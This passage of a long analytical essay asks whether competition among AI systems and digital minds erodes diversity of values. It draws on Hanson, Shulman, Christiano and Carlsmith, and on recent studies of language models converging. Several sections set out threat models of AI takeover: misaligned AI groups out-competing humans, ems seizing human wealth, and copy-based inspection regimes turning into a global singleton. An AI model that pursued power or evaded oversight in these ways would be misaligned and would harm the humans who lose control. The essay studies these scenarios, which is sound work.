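A worker's performance varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A superorganism could save a worker's state when it was performing best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. It would give the superorganism an advantage over self-interested workers, who would try to avoid deletion. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the one that learned best, and copy it to make the next generation.

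Saved copies would also make loyalty easier to maintain. The group could test one version thoroughly, run any number of copies, and replace them before experience changed their values. Its members could then agree not to undercut one another, without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

Such groups would need founders who accepted deletion. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other founders might fear death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Since hardware would go to whoever could pay most for it, Shulman thought even a modest productivity gain could let superorganisms crowd out emulations that depended on wages.

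Countries could prohibit superorganisms, but a country that allowed them might soon gain a decisive economic and military lead. Superorganisms might also take greater risks in war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy a rival but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attackers. Self-interested people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies. If competition left a trillion minds in ten superorganisms, only ten independent actors would hold power.

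In the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that sharing values has drawbacks and that property rights and contracts already provide most of the gains from cooperation. He pointed out that evolution and human organisations produce close agreement on small scales, as in a single brain or a team, but much less in a species or a nation. He accepted that workers with the same training might form somewhat larger loyal groups than exist today, but saw no reason for those groups to grow to cover a civilisation.

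Hanson also argued that a group that keeps returning to one saved mind loses what its other copies learn. If a thousand copies learn different things in a day, the group can keep only one of them as its template unless it can merge their minds. In his own book, short-lived copies do most of the work at a half or a third of the usual cost, but without the chance to learn from it. A permanent worker who improves by 0.1% a day would take almost two years to make up for costing twice as much. Superorganisms therefore have the clearest advantage in work that changes little, while copies with different histories might be more valuable in work where experience keeps adding up.

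### Variety through turnover

Even if every design eventually loses, a steady supply of new ones can keep several in use at once. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number:

L = λW.

The average number of designs in use is λW, where λ is the rate at which designs arrive and W is the average time each one lasts. If developers release 12 new designs a year and each lasts six months, an average of 12 × 0.5 = 6 are in use. The result is the same whether releases are evenly spaced or come in bursts, as long as the long-run averages are stable.

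Faster progress does not necessarily raise the average number of designs in use at once. If developers release 120 designs a year but each lasts only 18 days, the average is still about six. If designs are replaced sooner but released no faster, the average falls towards one, because the last design stays in use until the next arrives. Diversity is also lower when users are spread unevenly across designs. If the newest of six designs has 70% of users and the others have 6% each, the effective number of designs at order 2 is about two.

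How long a design lasts depends partly on the technology. Hanson observed on Overcoming Bias that new versions of software tend to dominate old ones. Some older ways of doing things last much longer. Cities are ten thousand years old, yet about half of all people still live outside them.

Assadi (2025), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, similarly argued that rapid technological change can prevent any institutional practice from taking over, because the conditions that favour it don't last. Hutchinson had proposed much the same explanation for the variety of plankton. Assadi warned that if technological progress slows or stops, selection may have time to finish. Variety that depends on changing conditions is therefore least secure in an economy where few new designs remain to be found.

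New designs also add little diversity if they are nearly identical, as they may be when rival developers seek the same gains, use the same tests and study one another's products. By Leinster and Cobbold's measure, six equally common designs with a pairwise similarity of 0.9 have an effective number of only 1.09. With a similarity of 0.2, the effective number is 3. New designs preserve more variety if developers serve different customers or cannot easily copy one another. In a later post on Econlib, Caplan also questioned whether innovators who were all copies of a few people would produce the many small improvements that Hanson expected.

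### What could stop one mind from taking every job?

Different jobs could support different minds if getting better at one job made a mind worse at others. Hanson argued that the copy with the best average performance across tasks might be much worse at each task than that task's specialist. He also expected minds to become less flexible with experience and, after a few centuries of subjective time, to be unable to compete with younger ones.

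But inflexibility may not preserve a variety of founders, because one archived young mind could be copied and trained for every career. One copy could become a lawyer and another an engineer. The clan would have many skills but only one founder, and if that founder's values survived the training, they would be present in every trade.

A generalist design that could load the knowledge and tools for each job, then clear them before the next, would further reduce the need for separate minds. It would resemble the flexible microbes that reduced diversity in models because each could do the work of several specialists. Whether it displaced specialist designs would depend on how much more it cost to run than they did. If a specialist costs $100 million to develop and does the work 10% more cheaply, it pays for itself only where the generalist would have cost more than $1 billion to run. Economic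 growth would bring more kinds of work above that threshold. But if generalists improved quickly, a specialist might lose its advantage before its developer recovered the cost.

Rare skills bring higher wages, which can protect a small clan that already has them. But in mass markets, those wages also give larger clans a reason to learn the skill, and exact copying lets them increase the supply quickly. Small markets may offer better protection, because expensive training isn't worthwhile for a few jobs. A passage from Hanson's book that Caplan quoted on Econlib suggests that larger clans would tend to supply mass labour markets, while smaller ones would more often serve niches.

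Employers might also want different minds on the same team. Hanson noted in 1994 that copies of one person could do badly in creative work because they thought too much alike, and in his book he expects successful teams to combine several styles of thinking. This could keep several clans employed, but employers could copy a successful team as a whole, and ten million copies of a five-person team would contain only five original minds.

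Identical minds would also share weaknesses. Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems the way germs trouble people. If everyone uses one design with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, there is a 1% chance that everything fails at once. With three equally reliable designs that fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same year is one in a million. But each user faces a 1% risk with any design, so a user who ignores the risk to everyone else has no reason to pick a less popular one.

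That changes if attackers concentrate on common targets. Suppose each design loses output to attacks in proportion to its market share, up to 20% when everyone uses it. A design that would be 5% more productive than its only rival without attacks then stops spreading at about 61% of the market. If it were more than 25% more productive, it would take the whole market. Attackers can thus protect a less productive rival, much as parasites protected slower hosts in Ichihashi's droplets, but only if the leading design's advantage is limited.

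### Agreeing to limit selection

Agents who foresaw that competition would eliminate them or force them to change might agree to restrain it. Shulman thought emulations would have strong reasons to do so. If a modification raised output but also increased the risk of insanity or a change of values, competition could force everyone to adopt it, much as it made the fish farmers in Alexander's example switch off their filters.

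An agreement could limit how fast minds copy themselves, prohibit dangerous modifications or cap each lineage's share of the population. A rule that no lineage could run more than 10% of all minds would guarantee at least ten lineages, but it would require a clear definition of a lineage and a way to count every running copy. One hidden copy that doubled every week would have more than a million descendants after 20 weeks. Inspectors would therefore need access to almost any computer able to run a mind, and Hanson expected surveillance on that scale to be hard to manage.

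Shulman proposed that rival superorganisms could inspect one another with joint teams containing copies from each side. The teams would work inside software that all sides could examine. They could send only short public messages, which would make it hard to pass on secrets. After each inspection, the members would return to earlier saved states and forget what they had seen. Any member could still warn the world about a violation. A country could then admit inspectors with less fear of spying.

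This system would move the world towards a singleton because it would have to cover everyone. A group left outside could copy itself freely and eventually outgrow the members. If the members could detect and stop such a group, they would together hold the highest authority, even if they remained separate in other respects. Shulman accepted this result and described how the inspection system could expand into a global singleton. Bostrom added that a singleton could allow experiments and intervene only when one threatened its constitution. Assadi, like Buterin, thought that strong defences might make a common authority unnecessary.

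Fast copying would give an agreement many chances to fail. Caplan argued on Econlib that thousands of years might pass for ems during one human year, so even if each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' wealth, the chance over that year would be about 40%. Regularly restoring inspectors to saved states could reduce this risk by keeping their loyalties fixed, but it could also keep bad rules in force. Shulman warned that identical, loyal police could enforce either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

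The agreement might also come too late to preserve the original variety, since it could protect only the kinds of mind that still existed or that someone had archived. Shulman feared that selection could give emulations inhuman values before they coordinated, and he suggested shaping the character of the earliest ones.

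## Are present-day AI systems becoming alike?

Language models, which many companies compete to sell, are the closest thing yet to the digital minds that Hanson and Shulman imagined. Researchers have found similarities in the models' answers, mistakes, internal workings and preferences, but they dispute how strong these similarities are, and competition is only one possible cause.

### Answers to open-ended requests

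In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto, from real chatbot users. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported on 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that made its choice of words fairly random. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with identical answers scoring 1.

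When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by rival companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs respond to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between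 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors at order 1 was 1.86. But time produced less variety than most of the other 11 topics they tried. With the most effective requests for originality, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

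People might choose the river just as often, since the metaphor is ancient. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people with models on creative tasks and found that the models' responses were much more alike than the people's.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that models are alike than agreement on correct ones, because two models that both answer a question correctly have to agree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options,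 the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In the set of 71 models, the fitted results imply that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 52% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

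The questions may explain part of this. Accurate models make most of their errors on hard questions, and one tempting wrong option may mislead them all. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong options. Whatever the cause, shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions received a correct answer from at least one model.

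Newer models also share errors across companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

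n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Five smaller open models had an average correlation of only 0.20.

Hossain and colleagues tried to control for question difficulty by using smaller models' errors to measure it, and the correlation among leading models' errors barely changed. But the smaller models' errors were almost unrelated to the leading models' errors, with an average correlation of 0.07, so they may be a poor measure of which questions are hard for leading models.

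*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Do they represent the world in the same way?

A model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that different models are converging on a single representation of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

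The researchers' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representation and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model's representation. They then counted how many of the neighbouring images had their captions among the neighbouring captions. Better language models matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, the most capable were the most alike.

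Huh and colleagues suggested several "selective pressures" behind this trend. For example, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger model is more likely to be able to express the best one. These pressures act on each model during training, so they would make a monopoly's models converge just as much as those of competing companies.

The convergence may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so larger models can score higher by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimated this effect by shuffling the inputs to remove any real match. After correction, the trend in overall similarity largely vanished, but different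 models still represented the same inputs as neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that the correction itself can remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question.

Even agreement about neighbours depends on how many candidates there are, because in a small collection the nearest caption may not be very similar to the original. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that an image model and a language model agreed on an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten in the original collection, but only 0.08 when they searched 15 million items. The models shared broad categories but arranged the items within them differently. Models of the same kind kept agreeing as the collection grew, so the drop between image and language models is only weak evidence about whether rival language models represent text alike.

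Similar representations don't guarantee similar reasoning either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) describes language models that represented their inputs similarly but reasoned differently. Models with random weights resembled one another even more than trained ones did, so some of the similarity must come from their shared architecture.

### Measured preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each outcome. Models that did better on a standard knowledge test had more similar preferences. The researchers suspected that overlapping training data caused this, but did not test it.

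Part of the trend could come from weaker models choosing less consistently. Suppose two models have identical preferences, but random noise accounts for half the variation in each one's scores. Their scores will correlate at only 0.5. If noise falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9, and the models appear to have converged even though their preferences haven't changed.

Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that they had no preference or that the answer depended on circumstances. When asked directly what they preferred, they gave these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with the setting in which the model was deployed.

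Some later work supports the original method. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference scores to seven newer models and predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, though the models' behaviour did not always follow those preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found stable economic choices, and trained an open model to almost exactly the intended level of risk tolerance. If developers can set preferences this way, similarities between current models don't show that capable models must have the same preferences.

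### What makes them alike?

Models may be alike because developers train them on much of the same public text. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, which is consistent with a cause that all the families share, such as training text. But features of the questions could produce the same pattern. Likeness caused by shared data would also be weak evidence about competition, because one company that trained ten models on this text would probably see similar results.

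Developers also use similar methods to refine their models after the initial training. Hossain and colleagues applied one such method to three small models, and the correlation between their judging errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That method alone is therefore unlikely to make models more alike. But leading developers train much larger models for much longer and combine many methods, so the result may not apply to their models.

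Copying a rival is more closely tied to competition. One way to do it is distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Reuters reports that China hopes this will offset tightening American limits on its access to chips. Hsiao (2026) also reported, in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

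Distillation between rivals is evidence that competition can cause convergence, because a company that is behind has a strong reason to copy the leader. It is not evidence of collapse, because it may keep a weaker developer in business, preserving the number of competitors even as their products become more alike. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones, so models in the same family can be alike without any copying between rivals.

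Selection by users or benchmarks would be the closest counterpart to natural selection. If customers leave models that admit when they don't know something, guessing spreads even if no developer changes its model. Benchmarks can have the same effect before a product has customers, if developers release whichever version scores highest. The studies of shared answers, errors and preferences measured how alike the models were but did not track which lost customers, so they cannot separate selection from the other causes.

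### Hiring with the same algorithm

Competition among users can also produce a monoculture, in which many rely on the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can all be worse off after adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and one applicant is much better than the rest. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Human recruiters overlook her 30% of the time, and one recruiter's mistakes don't depend on another's. An AI system overlooks her only 15% of the time, but if both firms use the same system, they always overlook her together. The firms' chances of hiring her are then:

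| Method of selection | First firm | Second firm | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| Only the first firm uses AI | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Both use the same AI | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

If neither firm uses AI, either one can raise its chance from 45.5% to 55.25% by adopting it. The other can then raise its own chance from 40.25% to 42.5% by adopting it too. Both end up worse off than when they started, like the fish farmers who switched off their filters. Here competition does cause the uniformity, although the two firms remain separate and their goals don't change.

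Kim and colleagues tested related predictions with real résumés and 20 language models. In one simulation, 20 firms hiring for the same job each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have rejected the same 75% of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable.

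Similarity was not always harmful in these simulations. When each firm could hire only one person, firms did best with the latest models from different companies, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the harm from more similar judgements. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found work tended to get jobs they preferred, since the firms competed for the same people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a serious risk in that model.

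### Differences that remain

Models still differ widely in some habits. *Mind the Gap* also reports that in scenarios that allowed a neutral answer, Meta's Llama models usually picked a side, while versions of a small Mistral model stayed neutral in nearly all of them. Both habits could persist because customers want different things. Someone who wants a quick decision may prefer a model that picks a side, while someone weighing a difficult moral question may prefer one that stays neutral.

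*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far leading models' responses deviated on 62 tasks and found that the models formed two groups. On the five tasks that separated the groups best, one group's scores were below 30% and the other's were above 80%. Within the second group, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90. Leading models can therefore fall into a few distinct groups whose members behave much alike.

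*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* also found persistent differences in strategy between companies' models in its tournaments: Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this hurt them, and Claude was quick to forgive. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, cooperation rose among agents built on one company's model and fell among those built on another's. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and a developer can change how its models behave in the next release. The results show that rival models behaved differently, but they don't show that competition protected those differences.

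### A short history

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If developers replace their main models every six months, only eight generations have passed since then. In that time, a type that started with half the market would have reached 52% with a 1% advantage per generation, or 68% with a 10% advantage. The slow selection that Bostrom feared would barely be visible yet, so the strong similarity already seen among AI systems probably comes more from shared data, shared methods and copying.

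Individual products come and go much faster than this. But a product's replacement often comes from the same company and inherits much of its design, so rapid turnover does not show that whole lineages are disappearing. Developers can also live on investors' money for years before their survival depends on sales.

The apparent trends towards likeness come mostly from comparing weaker models with stronger ones, not from tracking the same developers over time. Kim and colleagues compared models by accuracy, and Mazeika and colleagues by their scores on a knowledge test. Projecting these trends forward assumes that developers will keep improving their models in the same way. They might instead rely more on private data from different customers, which could make their models less alike.

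## Could competitors come to act alike and still keep different values?

AI models that behave alike may still want different things, if they want anything. The same is true of any agents that plan ahead, like the two traders, one of whom needed money to restore rainforests and the other to prove theorems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that power is useful for many different values, almost by definition. Agents with different goals therefore tend to seek the same means, such as money or power, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

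Suppose each of the two traders has $1 million, can earn 5% a year with continuous compounding, and cares only about how much it achieves by the end of a century. The best plan for both is to invest everything until the last day, when each will have about $148 million. This is true even if a hectare of forest costs $1,000 and a theorem costs $10,000. An observer who starts out unsure which agent is which will still be unsure after 99 years, because both were equally likely to save. Similar conduct therefore doesn't show whether values have converged.

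### Copying the best strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked what follows if every group can compete equally well. The name comes from an argument in game theory that in some games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it and win.

Christiano imagined a world where people control 99% of all resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people formed 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99% on average. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a similarly sized group of people has a counterpart that would gain the group about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence the group can later put to any use. He offered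 this as a premise for other arguments and had not proved it.

Diversity can collapse even when every group's expected share stays the same. If 100 equal groups fight a war that one of them must win outright, each has an expected share of 1%, as the assumption requires, but the effective number of groups falls from 100 to 1. If they instead compete in a million small, independent contests, each group will probably win within 3% of its expected 10,000. Perfect copying makes competitors equal, like the trees in Hubbell's theory, but it doesn't help a rare value recover. How long different values last then depends on how much the groups stake on each contest.

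### When copying fails

A rival's method may be secret, or may need equipment that only the rival owns, so copying it may take time. Suppose two groups with equal resources both grow at 5% a year until one finds a way to grow at 10%. If the other copies it after 20 years, the leader ends up with 73% of their combined resources, and the shares don't change after that. If copying takes a century, the leader ends up with more than 99%.

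Even a published method may be too hard to follow. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that people might not understand an AI's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. Christiano replied that he expected people to rely on AI systems that knew as much as their rivals about which resources would prove useful. That answer works only if those systems serve their owners, and getting them to do so is the problem AI alignment research tries to solve.

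Some groups could copy a strategy but refuse to. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) pointed out that a group may rule out lying and stealing, or reject a profitable method because it causes suffering. A group that cares about biological humans has to protect their fragile bodies, which gives its enemies an extra target. A group that doesn't mind its values changing can avoid spending resources on preserving them. Careless agents may gain an advantage by adopting methods they would have rejected after more thought.

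In a conflict, by contrast, a group may lose because it cares what happens if its rival wins. Dai gives an example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can surrender, wait or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A waits, B gets the same choices. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

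B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to B and a 50% chance is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from waiting. Pressing the button first would be worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Neither player presses the button, but B's willingness to press it decides the outcome. A could make every move B can, but has no reason to copy B, because A would rather lose than risk ruin.

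In reply, Ryan Greenblatt argued that once people can reliably control what AI systems want, most conflicts over the long-term future will be close to zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Taylor's argument depends on this zero-sum condition. Dai answered that the mere possibility of a destructive war breaks this condition, because one side can threaten mutual destruction and a more altruistic side can't credibly do the same.

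### What a value costs

Some values cost little to pursue, but even a small cost matters if it slows growth every year. Suppose one group grows at 5% a year and another, which spends a hundredth of its growth on something it values, grows at 4.95%. With continuous compounding, the slower group's size relative to the faster one halves in

ln 2 / (0.05 − 0.0495) ≈ 1,390 years.

If the groups began with equal resources, the slower one then has a third of the total. After 10,000 years it has less than 1%.

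But growth at 5% can't last that long. In 1,390 years the faster group doubles 100 times. If it had started with one kilogram of machinery, it would end with more than half the mass of the sun. The amount of growth still available therefore matters more than the number of years. If a group spends a fraction f of its growth on its values while its rival doubles n times, its relative size is multiplied by

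2^(−fn).

At f = 1%, a group loses about 7% of its relative size while its rival grows a thousandfold (ten doublings), and about 19% while its rival grows a billionfold (30 doublings). At f = 20%, the same billionfold growth leaves the group with 1/64 of its original relative size.

It also matters when a group spends resources on a value. In the table below, two groups start with equal resources, and only one of them spends any on a value.

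| How the group pays | Its share after 1,390 years | Its share after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at 4.95% instead of 5% throughout | 33% | 0.7% |
| Grows at 4.95% instead of 5%, but all growth ends after 500 years | 44% | 44% |
| Gives up 1% of its resources once, then grows as fast as its rival | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Spends nothing until growth has ended | 50% | 50% |

Bostrom's argument that competition removes traits that put an agent at a disadvantage applies most directly to the top row. An agent that has to rest or play music every day to remain itself continually uses time and resources it could have used to compete, whereas an agent that wants as much music as possible to exist eventually can wait until the end to make it.

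### Spending after the race

In 2012 Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to a race to colonise space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast, because they could wait until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies before devoting many resources to happy lives.

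Both civilisations would send probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe would need an enormous store of knowledge about navigation and engineering, and an instruction to create happy lives later might enlarge that store by one part in a billion. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After travelling ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days. Differences in the distances between stars, or a few meteorite impacts, would affect arrival times far more.

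The expansion of the universe limits how long selection for speed can operate, because galaxies more than some billions of light years away are receding too fast for anyone to reach. If there were always more unclaimed stars within reach, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

Speed also brings diminishing returns. Over a million light years, a probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light arrives about 9,100 years before one travelling at 99%, and needs about 3.5 times as much energy. Going from 99.9999% to 99.99999% more than triples the energy but saves less than a year. Greenblatt believed that colonists could send vast numbers of probes at nearly the highest possible speed with a tiny fraction of their resources, though he had not studied the question closely.

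Dai replied that colonists could still gain by sending more ships. In Dai's model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A spends an amount a of its half and B spends b, A's payoff is

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

When both players choose the best response to each other, each spends 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to divide it without a race, each would have finished with a whole galaxy's worth.

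If B is instead a Locust that doesn't care about keeping anything, it spends its entire 0.5. A's best response is to spend about 0.21. A then gets 29% of the new galaxy and keeps 0.29 of the old one, for a total of 0.59, while the Locust ends up with 0.71. A could copy the Locust and spend everything too, and each would get half of the new galaxy, but A would then have only 0.5, so it does better by its own values if it accepts a smaller share.

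Carlsmith therefore treats these as separate problems. Two groups that both want resources for later use can agree to stop wasting them, but a group that wants the race itself has nothing to gain from such an agreement. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would at first also burn resources for speed, wherever this let them reach more than they burned. As unclaimed territory ran out, they would have less reason to do so, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

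### Would the values last until then?

Hanson accepted that patient colonists could keep much of what they reached, but said this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human that patient. Present organisations are a poor guide to what such a probe could do, but they haven't shown much foresight or self-control. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson notes that projects costing over a billion dollars account for 8% of world production and usually run late and cost more than they are worth. He also asks why nations, religions and other long-lived groups don't save more, since investment returns have long exceeded economic growth and a patient saver could have bought future influence cheaply.

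Sexual reproduction may be one reason people discount the future. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so in natural selection a benefit to the child counts half as much as a benefit to the parent. Alan Rogers calculated in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994) that long-term interest rates should therefore be ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. A commenter on Hanson's post gave more weight to ageing, since people who expect to grow old and die have less reason to save for themselves. Neither reason would apply to a mind that copies itself exactly and doesn't age. In *Abstract Views Are Coming*, Hanson repeats his prediction that if competition lasts long enough, groups that care about the distant future and can plan for it will come to dominate.

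This supports Shulman's claim that patience would be competitive, but it doesn't show that many different aims would survive along with it. Hanson's conclusion in *On Evolved Values* (2021) is more troubling. He expected selection to produce agents that simply want more descendants, whether they were biological or artificial, and whether they competed as individuals or as whole communities. Evolution gave humans a jumble of desires that led to descendants in past environments, but an agent that simply wants descendants could work out directly what to do in new and varied ones. A world government wouldn't necessarily change this outcome, because selection would then favour agents good at winning its approval.

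The argument is strongest for creatures that can't reason well about the means to their ends. If a theorem-lover understands that it should grow first and prove theorems later, it makes the same choices as an agent that wants only growth, so selection doesn't favour either one. The extra reasoning uses some resources, but perhaps as few as Shulman's extra instruction. Hanson acknowledged that in some stable situations, maximising reproduction might also serve other values, though he doubted that they would last.

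The two agents behave differently when one decides that the race is over. If the theorem-lover stops growing a century too soon and its rival continues at 5% a year, the rival becomes about 148 times as large. Selection can therefore favour a love of growth if agents are likely to misjudge when to stop. An agent that waits until it is certain the race is over may never start on theorems. Bostrom's premises make this worse, because if competitors can always threaten one another, there may be no safe time to stop. Bostrom raised the possibility that agents who care about more than fitness might survive only by suppressing their other inclinations forever.

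Values could also disappear without any selection against them. Carlsmith described a pressure for agents to start valuing useful things, such as power, for their own sake. Suppose this changes one copy in 1,000 each generation, and none change back. After 1,000 generations, 37% of the copies still have the original aim, and after 5,000 generations fewer than 1% do. If only one copy in a billion changes each generation, more than 99.999% still have the original aim after 5,000 generations. Exact copying could easily keep errors that rare for stored instructions, though minds would still change as they learned. Bostrom suggested that an agent about to modify itself could give a trusted copy the power to undo the change within a set time.

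### What keeps a share secure?

If every group competes equally well and keeps its values, its future influence depends on what it owned at the start. A group that starts with 90% of all resources keeps 90%, because copying strategies perfectly doesn't even out the shares. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* observes that humanity now has all the power, so it could lose power against its will only by making a mistake. Christiano worried in particular that people might make the mistake of handing their resources to an AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

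People could also lose part of their share through impatience. Christiano thought that if people cared less than AI systems about the long term, the systems would gain a one-time advantage but not a growing one. Dai answered that losing a large share even once could waste much of the future's potential.

Property law could protect a group's fair share if someone enforced it reliably, but Bostrom doubted that anyone would. He expected more and less productive agents to steal from each other, with the more productive ones gaining overall. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what groups already owned, not unclaimed stars. A rule that divided those stars in advance would remove the reason to race for them, but someone would have to enforce it everywhere, as with the agreements to limit copying among digital minds.

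Defence could replace law if it were cheap enough. Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to win. A group that spends a fraction d of its resources on defence leaves at most 1 − d to steal, so an attack loses money if kd is greater than 1 − d, or

d > 1 / (1 + k).

If attackers have to spend nine times as much as defenders, a group of any size can deter thieves by spending 10% of its resources on defence. If attackers only have to spend as much as defenders, the group has to spend half. Every group would spend the same proportion, so defence alone wouldn't change their shares.

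This kind of deterrence works only against attackers who want a profit. If enemies with 99 times a group's resources would spend everything to destroy it, the group can survive even by spending everything itself only if k is above 99. Carlsmith noted that Locusts might build weapons without limit because they valued power for its own sake, which would rule out an agreement to disarm. He was surprised at how confidently people told him that defence would have the advantage in space.

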